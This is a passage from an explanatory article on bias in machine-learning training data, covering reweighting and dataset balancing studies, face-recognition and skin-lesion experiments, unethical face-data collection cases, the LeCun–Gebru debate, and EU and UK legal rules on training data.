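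If the model can't tell men's résumés from women's, reweighting makes matters worse. Without weights, it gives everyone a score equal to the overall hiring rate, 9%. If each woman counts four times, everyone's score falls to (800 + 400)/(8,000 + 8,000), or 7.5%, because the prejudiced decisions now count for more.

In 2012, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published a method that sets each record's weight by its combination of group and label. Here it would count each hired woman 1.8 times and each rejected woman 0.96 times, and each hired man 0.9 times and each rejected man 1.01 times. Both groups would then have a weighted hiring rate of 9%. But the method assumes that the rates should be equal, and it can't show which rejected women deserved a job. If the managers had mainly turned down mothers, the model would still learn to favor women without children.

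### Tests of balanced photographs

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing a dataset stops a model from amplifying the dataset's skew. They used MS-COCO and imSitu, the image datasets behind the cooking result, and trained a second program to guess a person's sex from the list of objects or the activity in the picture. With MS-COCO's own labels, the program guessed correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

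A model's mistakes should make sex harder to guess from its answers. The researchers therefore corrupted the labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's answers, which lowered the program's success rate at guessing sex to 60.5%. When the program used the model's answers instead, it was right 70.5% of the time. The researchers counted the difference, 9.9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates, as amplification.

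Wang and colleagues then discarded pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. Amplification did not fall. It was 10.4 points on MS-COCO, and on imSitu it rose from 20.5 to 21.6. They suspect that unlabelled details are the cause. For example, a collection might have equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in the cooking pictures, a model can treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, the model will report cooking more often for women.

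The test has two weaknesses. Balancing removed nearly three-quarters of the MS-COCO pictures, which made the models less accurate, so the result mixes the effect of balance with that of a smaller dataset. The second program received numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the data, and the extra detail in the scores could account for some of the measured amplification. Balancing did help on MS-COCO, where the second program's success rate on the model's answers fell from 70.5% to 63.2%.

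Changing the training process worked better. Wang and colleagues added a "critic", a network that tries to tell a person's sex from the main model's internal numbers. The main model minimises

L − λL_c

where L is its loss on the original task, L_c is the critic's loss and λ sets how much the critic matters. The model therefore benefits from discarding whatever helps the critic. With all the original pictures, this cut amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 on MS-COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, and cost 1.2 and 2.3 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. Blacking out the people entirely reduced amplification less and damaged accuracy far more.

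In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues questioned whether equal shares of each racial group are the right target. They trained models on 89 mixes of faces from four groups, which the dataset calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each. The models then judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same person.

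Training on equal shares of faces from the four groups did not produce equal accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 71.7% for African faces to 80.7% for Caucasian ones, and the variance between groups was 13.5. With 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group, the variance fell to 8.2 and average accuracy stayed at 74.8%. Some of the drop in variance is probably chance, since a similar mix with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2.

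A model trained only on Caucasian faces correctly matched or told apart 76.4% of pairs of Asian faces, while a model trained only on Asian faces managed 71.8%. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures. A dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can therefore still contain photographs that differ between groups. Adding pictures of people already in the data usually raised accuracy more than adding the same number of pictures of new people.

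There is still a good case for balance when the alternative is a collection of mostly white faces. *D3G* (2025) cites FairFace, a collection balanced by race, sex and age. Its creators found that their classifier worked better on unfamiliar collections with more non-white faces. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that raising the Caucasian share to 40% increased the variance to 16.5. They conclude that balance can help but is "neither necessary nor sufficient".

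Researchers now often treat balanced data as a starting point. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) begins with 1.3 million images balanced across four ethnic groups and changes the training method to reduce the remaining bias. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that faces from the same group do not contribute equally to accuracy for that group, so the number of faces per group is a poor guide to what a model can learn.

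### Scarce groups and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared two flaws in training data, using seven datasets on subjects such as income, crime and disease. They introduced the flaws into the training data in controlled ways and left the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative, as a prejudiced manager might.

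They looked only at people who should have received a positive answer, and measured how much more often the model gave one to the advantaged group than to the disadvantaged group. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for four of the datasets.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of the group's positive labels changed | All of them changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
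| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Employment, people who aren't white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, people with darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing a group entirely from the training data often changed little, but wrong labels could do great damage, especially where other features revealed who belonged to the group. When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it did in six of eight comparisons. Most of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence that leaving a group out can be better for its members. The results are a good reason to check labels before adding more data.

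Despite these results, scarcity may still do harm in face recognition. A model that predicts income from education and working hours can learn from men and still work fairly well for women, because the same facts matter for both, but a model that tells faces apart needs the details that distinguish people within each group. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled examples for testing, where even a small number can reveal a gap between groups.

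Underrepresentation in training data can hurt a model's performance for one group and not another. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to separate malignant from benign skin lesions and varied the patients' sex and age. The basic model did better on men when most or all of the training patients were men. It did about equally well on both sexes when the training data had equal numbers of each, and also when 95% of the patients were women.

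Balancing the ages didn't have the same effect. The models did best on patients aged 50 or under even when that group made up only 5% of the training pictures. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of disease in older skin. If so, more pictures of older patients might improve the model without closing the gap. The team ran each setup only five times and did no formal significance tests. An earlier study with more than 150,000 images found no significant performance gap between the sexes despite a male majority, so a large enough collection may partly make up for an imbalance.

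Reweighting and balancing work when developers know exactly which pattern to break. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on pictures of digits in which 99% of the examples of each digit had the same colour. Both improved accuracy on digits in unusual colours. But the researchers had created the link between digit and colour themselves and knew which pictures broke it. In a collection of real photographs, nobody may have recorded that children often appear beside people who are cooking.

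### The cost of collecting faces

Collecting more examples can harm the people it is meant to help. In 2019 Google wanted scans of people with darker skin so that face unlock on its upcoming Pixel 4 phone would work for them. That October the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors had targeted homeless Black people in Atlanta. Participants received $5 gift cards. Former workers said that supervisors had told them to describe the scan as a game and to hide that the phone was recording.

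The contractors worked through a staffing agency, Randstad, and one of them said Google may not have known that homeless people were being targeted. Google suspended the collection and said it was investigating. Collecting the missing data was a reasonable aim, especially after the "gorillas" error, but on this account the people who supplied it did not know what they were giving away.

In January 2019, a year after *Gender Shades* found large errors in IBM's software, the company released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs with measurements of facial features and skin colour. IBM offered it to researchers as a way to make face recognition fairer. In March, NBC News reported that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that many photographers and subjects did not know IBM was using them. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed reuse, but the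 people in the pictures had not given their consent. Illinois residents later sued IBM under the state's law on biometric data.

Sony tried to show that a company could collect such pictures properly. In November 2025 it released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts consent and fair pay with the usual practice of copying pictures from the internet. The journal article on the project, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compares FHIBE with 27 earlier collections used to test fairness. Only four of the 27 include a statement that the people in them had consented, and the creators of seven have withdrawn them.

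FHIBE is mainly a test set rather than a training set. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), its images vary in camera, lighting and distance as well as in the people shown, so researchers can check whether a model fails because of a person's skin tone or because the picture is badly exposed.

Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns and traced part of the problem to greater variety in their hairstyles. They also gave question-answering models pictures of people and asked what crimes those people might have committed. Dataconomy's *Sony AI launches world's first ethical bias benchmark for AI images* (2025) reports that toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he/him" pronouns. The question invites offensive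 answers, but that doesn't explain why some groups received more of them. The test also doesn't show which part of the models' training was responsible.

Collecting images with consent is expensive, so such collections are small. FHIBE has 2,000 people from 80 places, an average of 25 from each, which is too few to measure most national differences. The balanced training set in the 2026 face-recognition experiment has about 130 times as many images as FHIBE. Paying volunteers for a set of that size would be very expensive, which helps explain why developers keep taking pictures from the internet.

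### Is bias a data problem?

In June 2020, Twitter users tested PULSE, a program from Duke University that invents a sharp face to match a blurred one. It turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE's face generator had been trained on mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

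LeCun's claim is a plausible explanation of the Obama picture. Many faces fit the same blurred image, and a generator trained on mostly white faces will tend to produce a white one. Changing only the data can also have large effects, as the health algorithm's new label showed. Developers can make such repairs without waiting for new theory. LeCun soon added that bias can also come from a model's features, design, objective and use.

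Gebru was asking a broader question. A face-search program with equal error rates would still let police choose whom to scan, as officers did in South Wales. If a company sees bias only as a shortage of data, its natural response is to collect more, which can itself do harm, as the Pixel 4 scans show. It may never ask whether it should sell the product or who gets to object. Blaming the data also suits engineers, because it places the fault in what they were given rather than in their own choices.

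In her 2021 article *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers cannot balance a dataset perfectly, because they rarely have labels for every trait that matters. But they do control the model's design, and their design choices affect groups differently. For example, compressing a model so that it can run on a phone can greatly raise the error rate for a small group while barely changing the average.

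Wang and colleagues' critic is good evidence for Hooker's view, since it more than halved amplification without changing the pictures. A defender of LeCun's view could rightly reply that the model was still exploiting a pattern in the pictures. But a pattern nobody has labelled is hard to remove by editing the data, and the different training method worked without anyone having to find it.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* extends the argument to chatbots. It argues that cleaner data would be valuable but probably insufficient, because the models exaggerate biases in their data and develop others that the data lacked, and because many of their biases grow from one generation to the next.

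The second reason is the most persuasive, because cleaning the data could not have removed the prejudices that models developed about invented groups. The first is weaker than it looks, because it rests partly on Bianchi and colleagues' image study, which compared pictures with the workforce instead of with the training data. The third doesn't separate data from other causes, because developers also change their data with each generation of models.

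The paper recommends treating bias as a product fault. Independent testers would run a standard set of indirect tests on every model and publish the results. Regulators could then require each new model to be no more biased than the last, much as the US government gradually tightens energy standards for refrigerators. No one would have to settle whether the data was to blame, though people would still have to agree on which tests measure bias.

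Biderman and colleagues describe resampling and reweighting as trial and error, because developers can't yet predict which change to the data will produce the result they want. They also cite evidence that biases from a language model's first round of training persist after later adjustment, so such adjustment is not a reliable substitute for better data.

### What the law requires of training data

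The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on training data. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants and most software that identifies people by their faces. Their training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take steps to correct them and state what they assume the data measures. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

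These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities have a separate deadline.

Article 10 can most easily address representation bias, because an inspector can count who is in a dataset. Even this is difficult in practice, since *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports missing ages and racial groups even in the public face collections that scored best for inclusiveness. The duty to state what the data measures could expose a poor proxy, such as spending used to measure illness. Historical bias is harder to catch, because a company's hiring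 records can be complete and accurate and still show that its managers preferred men. The duty to look for discrimination covers such records, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define how developers should do this.

Even with representative data, a threshold can turn a small gap into a large one, though the Act has separate rules on accuracy and on feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Ordinary photo labelling and social-media feeds are not on the high-risk list, so Article 10 would not have applied to the "gorillas" label or to the extra weight Facebook gave to angry reactions. It is also unclear how much Article 10 would help with a hiring product built on another company's chatbot, because the seller may never see the chatbot's training text.

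Police in Britain already have a duty to check for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by Ed Bridges that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its live face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges said this was understandable but did not excuse the force from its duty.

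The government now plans a specific law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes powers and obligations for police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. These are high-level proposals, and Parliament has not yet passed the law.

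If the new body sets limits on error rates for each group at the threshold police use, it could catch a biased product without seeing its training data. The National Physical Laboratory found the gaps in Cognitec's software that way. Such a test would detect bias caused by scarce data, poor design or a badly chosen threshold, but it wouldn't affect whom officers decide to search for.
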